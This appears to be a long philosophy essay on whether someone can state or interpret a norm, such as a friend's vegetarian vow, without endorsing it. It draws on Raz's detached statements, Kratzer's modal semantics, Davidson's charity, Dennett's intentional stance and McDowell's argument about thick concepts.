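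Landay objects that no such person could exist, even in imagination, because the law does not settle every case. In *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Company*, a passenger sued after a thief took valuables from his cabin. Precedent made innkeepers liable for thefts from guests' rooms, but did not make railway owners liable for thefts from sleeping berths. No precedent settled whether a steamboat was more like an inn or a train. Vegetarianism has similar gaps. If someone makes a burger from beef grown from the cells of a living cow, it isn't obvious whether Ana's norm forbids eating it.

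This seems to limit the notion without destroying it, since the legal man can still answer the question about Friday even though he has no answer about the steamboat. Hard cases also raise a different worry, because a lawyer who answers the steamboat question must judge which precedent makes better sense of the matter, which makes it harder to claim that she is only reporting. Mullins mentions philosophers, including Ronald Dworkin and Riccardo Guastini, who go much further and doubt that anyone can describe the law without prescribing. The problem would be worse for a norm against "cruel" food if an outsider cannot apply the word.

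Hart had earlier looked for something like detachment in the work of the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who claimed that legal scholars make "ought" statements that describe the law without laying it down. Carpentier recounts how Hart, visiting Kelsen at Berkeley, suggested that the scholar merely mentions normative words, as if in quotation marks. When Kelsen rejected this, Hart compared the scholar to an interpreter in a prison camp. A German officer orders the prisoners to get up, and the interpreter says "Stand up!" in English, using the words without giving an order. Eugenio Bulygin objected that translating an order isn't describing one. Ben is even less like the interpreter than the scholar is, because no vegetarian has said anything about this stew for him to translate.

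### Whether the notion can be made to work

Luís Duarte d'Almeida argued in 2011 that it cannot, and that Raz's problem was a false one. McBride quotes his verdict that detached statements are "either pointless or uninformative", and sets out an objection of this kind. Ana already believes that she ought not to eat meat. All she can learn from Ben is that the stew contains beef, a plain fact about the stew, and she will draw the conclusion about what to do herself.

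The objection has some force in the dinner party case, but much less in Raz's other case, in which a Catholic expert in Rabbinical law advises his Orthodox friend. The friend knows the facts of his situation but not what his religion requires. The solicitor's client is equally ignorant about Friday. Both learn what a norm requires, though their adviser may not accept it.

Some argue that the problem is a false one. Landay reports that Duarte d'Almeida uses counterexamples to attack the claim it rests on. Landay goes further and calls that claim a conceptual error. People speak of what one ought to do in chess, at table and in court, and Landay thinks using the same expression in different settings needs no special justification. *Law's Language* (Wodak 2025) compares four leading accounts of what legal terms like "obligation" mean, and also concludes that prescriptive language is not a problem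 for positivists. But even if that is right, we still need an analysis of what Ben told the host.

McBride's answer is that a detached statement is a conditional in disguise. There are two ways to build the conditional, and they differ in how much the "ought" governs:

- Narrow scope: if Ana intends to do what vegetarianism requires, she ought not to eat the stew.
- Wide scope: Ana ought to make it the case that, if she intends to do what vegetarianism requires, she doesn't eat the stew.

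McBride rejects the narrow version because it would let people create obligations just by intending something. Anyone who intended to be a serial killer would then have an obligation to murder several people. The wide version avoids this because there are two ways to comply with it. Ana can decline the stew, or she can stop intending to live as a vegetarian. The aspiring killer can give up his ambition, and he ought to, because there is also a norm against murder.

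On this view the statement is true partly because of what vegetarianism requires and partly because of a norm of coherence, under which people should intend what their other intentions require. McBride has good reason to base this norm on intentions rather than actions. If a militant Catholic physically stopped the Orthodox friend from doing what his religion demands, the friend would be no less rational. McBride also has a reply to the charge that such statements are uninformative. If the beef is disguised, Ana learns from Ben's remark that eating the dish would clash with what she intends, which is more than a fact about its ingredients.

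This fits Ana rather well, since she can drop her commitment, but it fits taxpayers badly. McBride analyses "A ought to pay £80 income tax" as a requirement to pay if one intends to conform with the law. A tax evader with no such intention meets that requirement without paying, yet his lawyer would insist that, legally, he ought to pay the £80. McBride says that other norms determine whether he should conform with the law at all. That may be so, but the lawyer was saying what the law requires of him, and legal requirements apply even to people who never meant to obey them. Raz rejected conditional readings for his own reasons. In Carpentier's summary, the detached speaker speaks on the assumption that the norm is valid, rather than saying what would follow if it were.

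Hart eventually accepted the idea of detached statements, in two books published in 1982 and 1983. Carpentier calls this endorsement somewhat reluctant, but Scott Shapiro, quoted by McBride, says Hart "seized on" the idea because it explained how even the bad man can reason about the law in normative terms. Hart did not accept Raz's further view that anyone who sincerely accepts a law as binding makes a moral claim. He replied that a judge may apply a law simply because judges have a settled practice of applying laws from that source. Ben could take the same attitude to the rule of Ana's vegetarian society. If the society hired him as steward for its annual dinner, he might send back a dish containing gelatine and rebuke the cook, treating the rule as the standard for that evening without thinking it has any moral weight.

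Toh (2007), in *Raz on Detachment, Acceptance and Describability*, defends Hart's original account, on which a person who makes an internal legal statement partly expresses acceptance of some norms. Toh argues that a theory along these lines can deal with obvious counterexamples such as the solicitor, who expresses no acceptance of the deadline. Perhaps a detached speaker simulates acceptance and reasons as if she endorsed the rules, a view Mullins finds plausible but does not defend. An actor who says "I promise" on stage uses the words with their ordinary meaning without promising anything. Nobody can complain that the actor broke his promise, but the client can complain if the deadline was really Thursday, because the solicitor has told the client something true or false, even if she was also simulating acceptance.

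### Facts and rankings

Angelika Kratzer's semantics, which Mullins calls the orthodox account, explains how the solicitor's sentence can be true whatever she thinks of the deadline. "Ought" has one meaning, but its truth depends on two things that the context supplies. The first is a set of facts that the speaker holds fixed, which Kratzer calls the modal base. The second is a set of ideals, the ordering source, which may come from the law, a game, a religion or somebody's plans. The rule for deciding whether "It ought to be that *p*" is true goes roughly like this:

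1. Take every possibility in which all the facts in the modal base hold.
2. Rank these possibilities by the ideals. One possibility is at least as good as another if it satisfies every ideal that the other satisfies.
3. The sentence is true if *p* holds in all the top-ranked possibilities, and false otherwise.

In Mullins's baseball example, a spectator says, "It ought to be a walk," after a pitcher has thrown four balls. This is true whether or not the spectator likes baseball, because among the possibilities in which the pitcher has thrown four balls, the batter walks in those that rank highest by the rules of baseball.

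We can apply the rule to "Ana must not eat that" using a simple model with three possibilities and two ideals. In all three possibilities, the stew contains beef from a slaughtered cow and there are lentils on the table.

| What Ana does | She eats nothing from slaughtered animals | She gets some dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Eats the stew | No | Yes |
| Eats the lentils | Yes | Yes |
| Eats nothing | Yes | No |

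Ana's ranking uses both ideals, and eating the lentils alone ranks first because it satisfies both. She doesn't eat the stew in that possibility, so "Ana must not eat that" is true on her ranking. Ben's ranking uses only the ideal of getting some dinner, so eating the stew and eating the lentils tie for first. On his ranking, "Ana must not eat that" is false and "Ana may eat that" is true. Whether Ben's statement is true therefore depends on whose ranking the context supplies. If the host answers, "Nonsense, there's nothing wrong with beef," she has misunderstood which ranking he was using.

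But Ben's own ranking probably depends on more than the food. He expects his friends to keep their commitments, and Ana has committed to not eating meat. Given that ideal, Ben also ranks the lentils first. He could then sincerely say "Ana must not eat that" by his own standards, while still thinking that the norm against eating meat has no authority over anyone. This "must" would lapse if Ana gave up vegetarianism, whereas Vera's would not.

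Kratzer's two parameters also allow for Ben's verdict on the sweets, which combined his beliefs about the ingredients with Ana's norm, because the facts and the ideals can come from different people.

The host can't tell from any of this whether Ben accepts the rule himself. Mullins thinks that people who use words like "ought" and "must" normally suggest that they endorse the rules in question, but don't assert it. He classes this suggestion as a conversational implicature, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for something that listeners infer from a speaker's choice to say what he did. Speakers can cancel such a suggestion. Ben can say, "Ana must not eat that, not that I see anything wrong with it," without contradicting himself. He can also cancel it by eating the beef himself. For Mullins, a statement is detached when the speaker or the situation has cancelled the suggestion. By contrast,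 a speaker who says that Ana "knows" something can't cancel the implication that it is true.

*Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment* argues that Raz's examples are not normative statements, because their "oughts" are either relative to a norm or not normative. Kratzer's semantics makes every "ought" relative to some set of ideals, and Mullins agrees that nothing in the meaning of a legal statement is itself normative. McBride calls detached statements normative in the thin sense that they specify what is correct by some rule. These writers disagree about what counts as "normative", but on all of their views Ben can speak truly about the stew without sharing Ana's opinion of beef.

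### "Must" and "have to"

Ben might have chosen his verb better. Mullins leaves aside the difference between "must" and "ought", which linguists treat as one of strength, but many speakers of English also seem to hear a difference between "must" and "have to". Compare these remarks at the door of a club:

- "You have to take your hat off in here. It's a silly rule, if you ask me."
- "You must take your hat off in here. It's a silly rule, if you ask me."

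Someone who says they "have to" do something and then rejects the requirement sounds like they are grumbling, but with "must" they sound a little as if they had changed their mind between sentences. *Normative Language in Context* (Silk 2019) treats "must" and "may" as words people use to take a stance and coordinate on how to act. If "must" is used to make a demand, it would be odd to make one and immediately disown it, while "have to" could leave open where the demand came from.

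How two sentences sound is weak evidence. Americans use "must" for obligations less often than the British do, so the second remark may sound stiff to them for reasons unrelated to endorsement. The resistance also weakens when the speaker names the source of the obligation. "Legally, you must tell the police, though it's a wicked law" seems perfectly good. At most, detachment is harder with a bare "must" than with a qualifier like "legally."

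The contrast would still matter to Mullins's theory, which traces the suggestion of endorsement to how much information a speaker gives, not to which words he picks. Grice expected implicatures of that sort to survive when a speaker swaps one expression for another with the same content. If "have to" and "must" have the same content and only "must" suggests endorsement, then at least some of the suggestion comes from the verb. Ben could avoid it by choosing another verb, much as he can say "believes" instead of "knows". He couldn't simply replace "must" with "have to", because "Ana doesn't have to eat that" means that she is free to refuse. He would say "Ana can't eat that" or "Ana has to leave that one". Raz's speaker said "should not", which probably made the suggestion easier to avoid.

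### Whether Ben has to accept the norm's authority over Ana

Ben can say truly what the norm against eating meat requires of Ana without accepting that it has authority over her. If "must" suggests that he accepts its authority, he can cancel the suggestion or use another word. He has to accept the norm's authority over her only if he means that she really ought to leave the stew because eating animals is wrong.

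But saying what a norm requires of someone is not enough to attribute a commitment to her. Ben could rank Carla's options by vegetarian ideals too, and say truly that by those standards she must not eat the stew. Carla eats meat and has never promised not to, so he would not be treating her as bound by those ideals. A ranking can come from any norm, including one that nobody has held for centuries. For example, the priest of Jupiter in ancient Rome was not allowed to touch a goat, and a historian can say what that rule would require of Ben without thinking that he is bound by it.

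To attribute the commitment to Ana, Ben has to add that she has bound herself. This requires him to recognise only the authority of her own undertaking, which he can do even if he eats beef himself.

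## How much agreement an interpreter needs

Ben can treat Ana's announcement as an undertaking only because he understood it. If she had made it in a language he didn't know, he could not have said what she had bound herself to do. So even someone who rejects a commitment has to interpret the person who holds it, and some philosophers think interpretation requires a great deal of agreement.

### Interpreting someone from scratch

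Donald Davidson studied the hardest version of the task, which he called radical interpretation. The interpreter doesn't know what the speaker's words mean and has no detailed knowledge of what she believes. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, follows W. V. Quine in assuming that the interpreter's only evidence about her attitudes is which sentences she accepts as true. The interpreter can also see what is going on around her when she accepts them.

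Whether a person accepts a sentence depends both on what she means by it and on what she believes, so her acceptance doesn't by itself reveal either one. An interpreter who knew what she meant could work out what she believed, and one who knew what she believed could make a good guess at what she meant. But he knows neither, which is like having to find the first of two numbers knowing only that they add up to ten.

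Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that most of the speaker's beliefs are true by the interpreter's own standards, then looks for meanings that make the speaker's sentences true, as far as possible, in the circumstances where the speaker accepts them.

Suppose Ana's grandmother speaks only a language that Ben has never heard. He spends a day in the kitchen with her and writes down ten sentences that she clearly means sincerely. He has already worked out every word except *dorva*, though a real radical interpreter would have to work out all the words together. He thinks *dorva* means either "made with meat" or "hot".

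| What she says | What she is talking about | True if *dorva* means "made with meat" | True if *dorva* means "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That is dorva" | A cold beef pie, a cold ham sandwich, a cold chicken salad | 3 | 0 |
| "That is dorva" | A lamb pie straight from the oven | 1 | 1 |
| "That is not dorva" | Steaming lentil soup, steaming potatoes, bread straight from the oven | 3 | 0 |
| "That is not dorva" | A cold apple, a cold cheese sandwich | 2 | 2 |
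| "People must not eat dorva food" | Food in general | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ben should choose "made with meat". If *dorva* meant "hot", the grandmother would believe that a cold ham sandwich was hot and that the soup she was blowing on was not. When Ben chooses a translation, he also attributes beliefs to her.

Davidson's "right in most matters" is a judgement about overall fit rather than a tally, and the numbers only illustrate it. If it were a tally, Ben could raise the score of his preferred translation just by writing down more remarks about cold apples. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, also doubts that anyone could find an agreed way of counting beliefs. Davidson tempers charity with simplicity, hunches about social conditioning and knowledge of the mistakes people tend to make. Attributing to a speaker a mistake about the soup in front of her counts more heavily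 against a translation than attributing one about the age of the earth.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into two principles. Under correspondence, which the table relies on, an interpreter should find the speaker's beliefs mostly true, and under coherence he should find them mostly consistent. If the grandmother had also seemed to say that people may eat ham sandwiches, Ben would have had reason to check his translation before concluding that she contradicts herself.

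### Most matters, but no particular one

Ben thinks the tenth sentence is false on either translation. He still chooses the first, and so attributes to the grandmother the norm he rejects in Ana. Charity requires him to find her right about most things, but not about any particular thing, just as an exam with a pass mark of sixty per cent doesn't require a correct answer to any particular question.

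Ben needs the agreement even to disagree. Davidson says that the method cannot eliminate disagreement and that its purpose is to make meaningful disagreement possible. If Ben had not learned from the other nine sentences that the grandmother was talking about meat, he would not have known what she was forbidding and could not have rejected the prohibition.

Charity can favour attributing a norm that the interpreter rejects, even when another translation initially produces more agreement. Suppose Ben retranslates "People must not eat dorva food" as "I never eat dorva food". All ten sentences are now true, and the disagreement has disappeared. An interpreter who wanted only to maximise agreement might turn every foreign prohibition into a report of somebody's habits. But Ben will hear more than ten sentences. Suppose the grandmother watches a neighbour eat a sausage and applies the same verb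 to him. If the verb means "never eats", she is denying something she can see happening. If it means "must not eat", she is expressing a norm that Ben rejects but easily understands. The second reading makes better sense of her, so charity favours it here.

Interpreters who share a language face the same choice on a smaller scale. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls differ in where the smaller mast stands, so he may have mistaken one for the other. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" in his own way. Similarly, if Ana has vowed not to eat meat and orders tuna, Ben can conclude that she has lapsed or that she doesn't count fish as meat. Davidson thinks that no general principle or appeal to evidence can force an interpreter to attribute such a difference to beliefs rather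 than concepts. In practice, Ben can ask her. The choice matters because Ana has broken a commitment only if her vow covered fish.

Davidson goes much further, arguing that because interpreters need so much agreement to get started, we could never be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours. He points out that the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who claimed that Hopi and English could not be "calibrated", conveyed the content of Hopi sentences in English. Davidson also imagines that we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they seemed to tell us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood their Saturnian.

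This argument limits what beliefs an interpreter could have grounds for attributing to someone. Whether it also limits what beliefs someone could have depends on Davidson's further view that beliefs are by nature discoverable by an interpreter. Ben's disagreement with Ana is well within both limits, since they agree about cows, kitchens, hunger and what happens to animals in slaughterhouses.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

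Davidson's interpreter wants to understand what someone is saying. Dennett starts from the problem of predicting what something will do, and it need not be able to speak. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines playing chess against a computer and describes three ways of predicting its next move:

- From the physical stance, the player uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. He could in principle follow the electricity through the circuits until a move came out, though nobody could do this in practice. This stance is useful mainly for breakdowns, as when he predicts that the machine won't respond because it isn't plugged in.
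- From the design stance, he uses the program and assumes that every part will work as it should. Most people predict alarm clocks this way, without knowing whether there is a spring or a battery inside.
- From the intentional stance, he treats the machine as a rational agent with information and goals, and expects it to make the best move it can.

Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move.

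Dennett's *True Believers* sets out the steps of the intentional stance. Suppose a chess computer can take Ben's knight but will lose a rook if it does.

1. Ben decides to treat the computer as a rational agent.
2. He works out what it ought to believe, given its situation. It ought to believe that taking the knight will cost it a rook.
3. He works out what it ought to want, given its purpose. It ought to want to win, and so to keep its rook unless it can get something better in exchange.
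4. He works out what an agent with these beliefs and desires ought to do, which is to leave the knight alone.
5. He predicts that the computer will leave the knight alone.

The move from step four to step five depends on the rationality assumption that the system will do what it ought to do, given its beliefs and desires. Ben could be right about everything in the first four steps except the computer's rationality, and the computer might still take the knight because of a design flaw. Without the assumption, as Dennett says, nothing would rule out the computer doing "something utterly stupid", and Ben could predict nothing from the beliefs and desires he had attributed to it.

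The "ought" in step four doesn't express approval or a moral demand. If Ben knows that a poisoner wants to escape notice, he can work out that she ought to choose a poison with no taste, and predict that she will. He relies on her aim without having to accept it, as in Raz's detached statements.

On Dennett's version of charity, an interpreter should attribute to a system belief in all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will consist mainly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the bar stool has true beliefs that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. Dennett also tells of a stranger who rang a biologist from a bar to ask whether rabbits were birds, and swore as he hung up after hearing that they were not. Dennett wonders whether the man could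 really have believed that they were, and thinks we would need some further explanation to be persuaded.

The interpreter begins by assuming that the other agent is perfectly rational and lowers his estimate when he has to. When a prediction fails, he usually suspects ignorance before irrationality. If Ana helps herself to the stew, Ben will assume nobody told her about the beef.

### Sharing standards of reasoning but not goals

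Chess shows that an attributor needs to share little with the agent he is predicting. When Ben plays against a computer, they have opposite goals. But he can predict its moves only if he can recognise a good way for it to pursue its goal, so he has to share its standards for judging moves. He doesn't have to apply them as well as the computer does, though his predictions will be worse if he can't. Chess programs can now beat every human player, so Ben can be sure that the computer will win even if he doesn't know how it will do so.

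Dennett extends the point to creatures on a distant planet that are as unlike human beings as possible. If natural selection has shaped them, an observer can identify what helps and harms them, work out what information they need, and begin to attribute beliefs and desires. The observer doesn't have to suppose that they share any human hopes, pleasures or attitudes, and needs only the categories of rationality, perception and action. The creatures might even perceive things by radar. Dennett does expect them to share our belief in logical truths, and doesn't expect them normally to want their own destruction.

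The slogan "reasoning, not goals" needs qualifying, because the interpreter also makes assumptions about goals. In step three, he attributes the desires that the system ought to have. For people, Dennett begins with survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain. If someone says she is eating because she wants food, nobody asks why she wants it. Bizarre or harmful desires, like false beliefs, need a special explanation. But these defaults depend on what the agent needs rather than on what the interpreter wants, so a celibate interpreter can still assume that most other people want sex.

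Davidson's argument in his 1974 paper doesn't directly show that people must share most of their values, because it uses only the attitude of accepting a sentence as true. He says that a fuller theory would include attitudes such as wishing a sentence true or intending to make it true. The argument therefore doesn't directly settle how strange a person's values can be before an interpreter can no longer attribute them.

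There is some reason to expect a looser limit of the same kind. If a dinner guest refuses any plate with an odd number of peas on it, Ben can attribute this rule to him after watching him count the peas, push one off the plate and happily eat the rest. Ben can do this because the guest is otherwise easy to understand. He gets hungry, prefers his food warm and doesn't like people staring at him. If all his aims were as odd as the one about peas, Ben would have trouble telling which of his movements were attempts to do anything. Ben needs to see how the man's actions serve his aims, but he doesn't have to think the aims are good, since even wicked people are often very easy to interpret.

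Ana's norm needs only a short explanation compared with the guest's rule. She refuses meat even when she is hungry because she thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food. Ben can understand this as a reason even if he thinks it is a bad one.

### Why rationality alone is not enough

Assuming that an agent is rational doesn't settle which beliefs and desires to attribute to her, because the assumption only concerns how beliefs, desires and actions fit together. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, says that the rule "assume that the animal does what it thinks will produce what it wants" is true by definition, which makes it a poor guide to what the animal wants. If Ana leaves the stew, she could be acting rationally because she thinks it wrong to eat beef, because she dislikes the smell, or because she hopes for a larger helping of pudding.

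Bennett adds a unity condition. An interpreter may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if those beliefs and desires unite episodes that otherwise have nothing relevant in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. A simple trigger explains everything it does, so nothing justifies saying that it thinks it will get food. But if it seeks food in many different ways, in response to many signs, only the idea of getting food unites the cases. Bennett thinks this is why people object to saying, as Dennett is willing to, that a thermostat believes the room is cold.

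Bennett's condition works well for Ana. She refuses beef stew, ham, cheese made with calves' rennet and, once she knows what is in them, sweets made with gelatine. These foods don't look, smell or taste alike, so distaste is a poor explanation. Making each of them involves slaughtering an animal, and Ben has to use that idea to describe what she avoids, but he doesn't have to mind the slaughter himself.

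Attributing a commitment to someone involves holding them to a standard, not just predicting what they will do. Suppose Ana eats a bacon sandwich at two in the morning. If Ben were only trying to predict her behavior, he would lower his estimate of how much she cares about animals, or of how rational she is at that hour. Because he also holds her to a standard, he can say that she has broken her commitment. Beisecker (2017) makes this distinction in *Whither Normativity?*, in a discussion of the philosopher Bruno Mölder. Beisecker argues that people can depart dramatically from the norms of rationality to which others properly hold them and still be interpretable. On this view, people usually act rationally because others have trained them to, so rationality is a product of the practice of interpreting people rather than something interpreters must presuppose.

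Beisecker's view changes what the attributor has to share. Ben still needs standards of reasoning to say where Ana has gone wrong, but he doesn't have to assume that she will always meet them.

### Agents very unlike the interpreter

Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity as an alternative to charity in a 1973 paper, "Reference, Meaning and Belief". Under this principle, the interpreter looks for a pattern of relations among the speaker's beliefs, her desires and the world that is as similar as possible to his own. In practice, he attributes the beliefs he would have in her place, including the mistakes.

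Suppose the cook made the lentil soup with beef stock, and nobody told the grandmother. If *dorva* means "made with meat", she is wrong when she says that the soup is not *dorva*, and only eight of her ten sentences are now true. Translating the word as "visibly made with meat" would make nine true, so a simple count favours the less natural translation. The principle of humanity favours "made with meat", because Ben would have made the same mistake about the soup. He can test this by showing her the bones in the pot. If she puts down her spoon, he was right to attribute a mistake to her rather than an odd concept. Davidson would probably agree, since he allows for errors that the interpreter can explain. But he treats them as exceptions to a policy of finding agreement, whereas Grandy makes them central to his principle.

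The principle of humanity therefore lets an interpreter treat people as wrong about a great deal, provided that their errors make sense in their circumstances. An interpreter can attribute to an ancient astronomer the belief that the sun goes round the earth, because the interpreter would have believed it too with only the astronomer's evidence. The principle is harder to apply to agents whose minds or bodies are very different. If Ben imagines himself in a dog's place but keeps his own tastes, he will conclude that the dog finds rotting fish disgusting. If he also imagines having the dog's nose, appetites and upbringing, he is no longer using any of his own attitudes to work out the dog's.

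In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stephen Stich argued that similarity is part of what belief reports mean. When Ben says "Ana believes that eating meat is wrong", he means roughly that she is in a state similar to the one that would lie behind his own words if he sincerely said, "Eating meat is wrong." Ben doesn't have to be in that state himself, but he has to be capable of something like it. Stich also thought that people readily attribute beliefs to one another without expecting much rationality. He saw Dennett's view as different in this respect, since it counts as an intentional system anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict by assuming that it will behave rationally, according to Stich's summary quoted in Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*.

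People can be similar to different degrees and in different respects, and the context determines which respects matter. Suppose a four-year-old says, "Eating meat is wrong," but doesn't know that sausages come from animals. She resembles Ana in what she says and how firmly she says it, but not in what she would conclude from it. A parent who wants to know whether she will make a fuss at lunch may say that she believes it, while a philosopher interviewing her about ethics may say that she doesn't.

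On Stich's view, reports of this kind get worse the less the agent resembles us. If a creature were alien enough, none of our sentences would express a state similar enough to its own, and there would be no good answer to what it believes. Dennett could still call it a believer if treating it as rational yielded good predictions. The creature might have a rich mental life on either view, but on Stich's we would lack the words to report it.

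Differences in interests may be a greater obstacle to interpretation than differences in perception. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* gives the example of bees, which see ultraviolet colours that people cannot. An interpreter who knows some optics can take account of those colours without seeing them. Interests also affect how people use words. Seawater contains far more substances besides H2O than a cup of tea does, yet people call only the seawater "water", apparently because of what they care about. Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could speak, we could not understand it, and the paper suggests that this is mainly because lions have different interests. But it also argues that a correct interpretation of the lion has to follow the lion's interests, not the interpreter's.

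### Whether interpretation has a single standard

Davidson and Dennett each give interpretation a single governing aim, but not the same one. Curry (2018), in *Interpretivism and norms*, argues that people attribute beliefs for many purposes and by many standards. His example is a Catholic parishioner who says that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing" but attends mass every Sunday, recites the creed and never misses a parish barbecue. Her deacon takes her at her word and concludes that she doesn't believe in the resurrection. Her priest concludes that she does, because he thinks that taking a thoughtful part in the life of the Church is the surest sign of belief. By stipulation, the two men agree about everything she does, thinks and feels, and differ only over what counts as believing.

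Curry considers three ways of settling the dispute:

| Philosopher | Standard for attributing beliefs | Who would be right about the parishioner |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Intelligibility | Whoever makes the most rational sense of her |
| Dennett | Prediction | Whoever can better predict her behaviour over time |
| Mölder | Community norms | Whoever interprets her as a competent member of the community would |

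Curry replies that people do all three things, and more. They attribute beliefs to judge others, to influence how they behave and to manage what third parties think of them. He cites research suggesting that people in collectivist cultures are less likely than people in individualist ones to attribute abnormal beliefs to their compatriots. People also form a more detailed picture of what members of their own group believe than of what outsiders believe. He sees no reason to think that someone trying to predict a friend's behaviour and someone trying to look cool in front of friends will, or always should, identify a belief with the same pattern of behaviour.

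Philosophers who explain belief through interpretation must therefore either deny that any norm of interpretation helps determine what a person believes or say that different norms do so in different contexts. Curry prefers the first option, but thinks that on either one the parishioner may believe in the resurrection relative to the priest's way of modelling belief and not relative to the deacon's. He compares this to a raspberry that looks dull red to him and brighter to a bear, though neither misperceives it.

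The variety Curry describes doesn't establish this by itself, since people also use different standards to judge whether someone is healthy, and some of those standards are bad. His stronger evidence is the stipulation that the priest and the deacon have no facts left to discover. But then they may just be using "believe" in slightly different ways. Curry says they might agree on a more detailed description of the parishioner's attitude, as sceptical but reverent, and still disagree about whether to call it belief.

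*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* reports Robert Williams's complaint that one way of reading Dennett is circular. If what Ana believes depends on Ben's point of view, and Ben's point of view consists partly of his beliefs, then Ben's beliefs depend on somebody else's point of view, and so on. Curry's relativism seems open to the same complaint.

Curry's argument counts against the idea that one ideal interpretation, whether the most charitable or the most predictive, settles every case, but it leaves room for a looser common standard. Curry accepts that models of belief must be about how a person takes the world to be, and that any useful interpretation makes her intelligible to some extent. He also expects people from the same culture to agree about most of one another's beliefs, because they grow up imitating, teaching and correcting one another.

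After hearing about Ana's bacon sandwich, the host may say that Ana can't really believe that eating meat is wrong. Ben, who has heard Ana argue about it for years, may say that she does believe it. On Curry's view, they could both be right. But they can agree that Ana has bound herself not to eat meat, and that by her own standard she shouldn't have eaten the sandwich.

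## Whether an outsider can follow a practice without holding its values

Ana's standard has been easy to apply so far, because anyone can find out which foods come from slaughtered animals. Suppose she had vowed instead never to eat anything cruelly produced. Ben would have to work out whether she may eat honey, eggs from caged hens, or milk from a farm that sells its calves for slaughter, and he couldn't do that by reading a list of ingredients. If only people who care about animals as Ana does can judge such cases, Ben can't say what her vow requires unless he shares her values.

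Philosophers call "cruel" a thick concept because someone who calls an act cruel both condemns it and partly describes it. "Wrong" is a thin concept because a person can call an act wrong without saying anything about why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label "thick" to Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), but the argument that outsiders have trouble with such words is a few years older.

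### McDowell's observer

John McDowell made the argument in 1981. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs it with an imaginary observer, Theo, who watches a community like an extremely detached anthropologist. Theo writes down everything that people there call cruel but doesn't try to understand why they mind it. The question is whether he could learn to predict what they will call cruel next.

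Theo might note that they applied the word to a boy who set fire to a cat's tail, a teacher who read a shy girl's diary aloud to the class, and a man who told his dying father that nobody would come to the funeral. These acts have no movement, sound or injury in common. Anyone who sees what was bad about them could easily think of a fourth, but Theo has only his list to go on. Blomberg calls such a concept "shapeless". Nobody could finish describing everything it covers without using evaluative words.

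McDowell's target was non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes such as disapproval rather than beliefs. In Blomberg's reconstruction, the argument has four premises:

1. People can apply at least some moral concepts correctly or incorrectly, and aren't merely letting off steam with them.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, any concept that people can apply correctly or incorrectly picks out a natural kind, a class of things that a scientist could describe without mentioning values.
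3. If a concept picks out a natural kind, Theo could in principle learn what it applies to.
4. There is at least one moral concept that people can apply correctly or incorrectly but that Theo could not learn to apply, even in principle.

If all four are true, some moral concept that people apply correctly or incorrectly picks out no natural kind, so non-cognitivism is false.

Ben doesn't need to settle non-cognitivism, since he only needs to know whether Theo would fail. McDowell requires less of an outsider than readers sometimes suppose. Discussing words for virtues, he says it need not be difficult to predict how people will use such a word without sharing their admiration for what it describes. Theo's trouble is that he hasn't tried to make sense of that admiration. So if McDowell is completely right, Ben has to understand why Ana minds what happens to hens, but he doesn't have to mind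 it himself.

Theo might not fail. Plenty of words that have nothing to do with values are hard to define in other terms. Wittgenstein pointed out that chess, patience and throwing a ball against a wall have no obvious feature in common, yet children learn to use the word "game". So if Theo can't find a feature that all cruel acts share, the reason may not be that he lacks the values. He may not need to find one, either. Blomberg reports Jonathan Dancy's argument that connectionist models, networks that learn from examples, show that it is at least possible for a natural creature to master a shapeless concept. Dancy was thinking of people learning their own morality, but a patient outsider might pick up a pattern in the same way.

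McDowell's side also has to accept some controversial views. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts are irreducible must hold that they are shapeless, and must therefore accept radical versions of holism and particularism. Roughly, holism is the view that a feature that makes one act cruel may count against another act's being cruel, and particularism is the view that no general principles determine which way it will count.

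### Replies from Hare and Blackburn

R. M. Hare thought that an outsider could follow a practice without holding its values. He imagined a hard-bitten person who recognises the qualities that other people call kind but doesn't value them. When he meets someone new with very similar qualities, he needs only to be confident that other people will admire her to predict that they will call her kind too.

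Blomberg thinks Hare missed the point by assuming that the qualities people call kind are purely descriptive, which McDowell denied. In Blomberg's view, Hare also wrongly took his opponents to be saying that an outsider must accept the community's values. Blomberg puts the burden of proof on Hare, who has to show that every thick concept contains a separate description, whereas McDowell needs only one that doesn't.

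Hare doesn't make the best use of his example, though. A swindler who lives off kind people has to recognise them in unfamiliar situations, and he can become extremely good at this without thinking any better of them. But unlike Theo, he has a shrewd idea of what moves kind people and why others are grateful to them.

Simon Blackburn defended non-cognitivism differently, by denying that it needs natural kinds. He sees no reason to expect everything a thick concept covers to share one feature. He thinks people can still be consistent as long as they worry when they react differently to two cases and can't find a difference between them. So he can concede that Theo couldn't follow how some concepts are used, and he gives "funny", "gross" and "divine" as examples. If a comedian promises to tell only funny jokes at a wedding, a guest with no sense of humour can hardly tell whether the comedian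 has kept the promise, except by listening for laughter.

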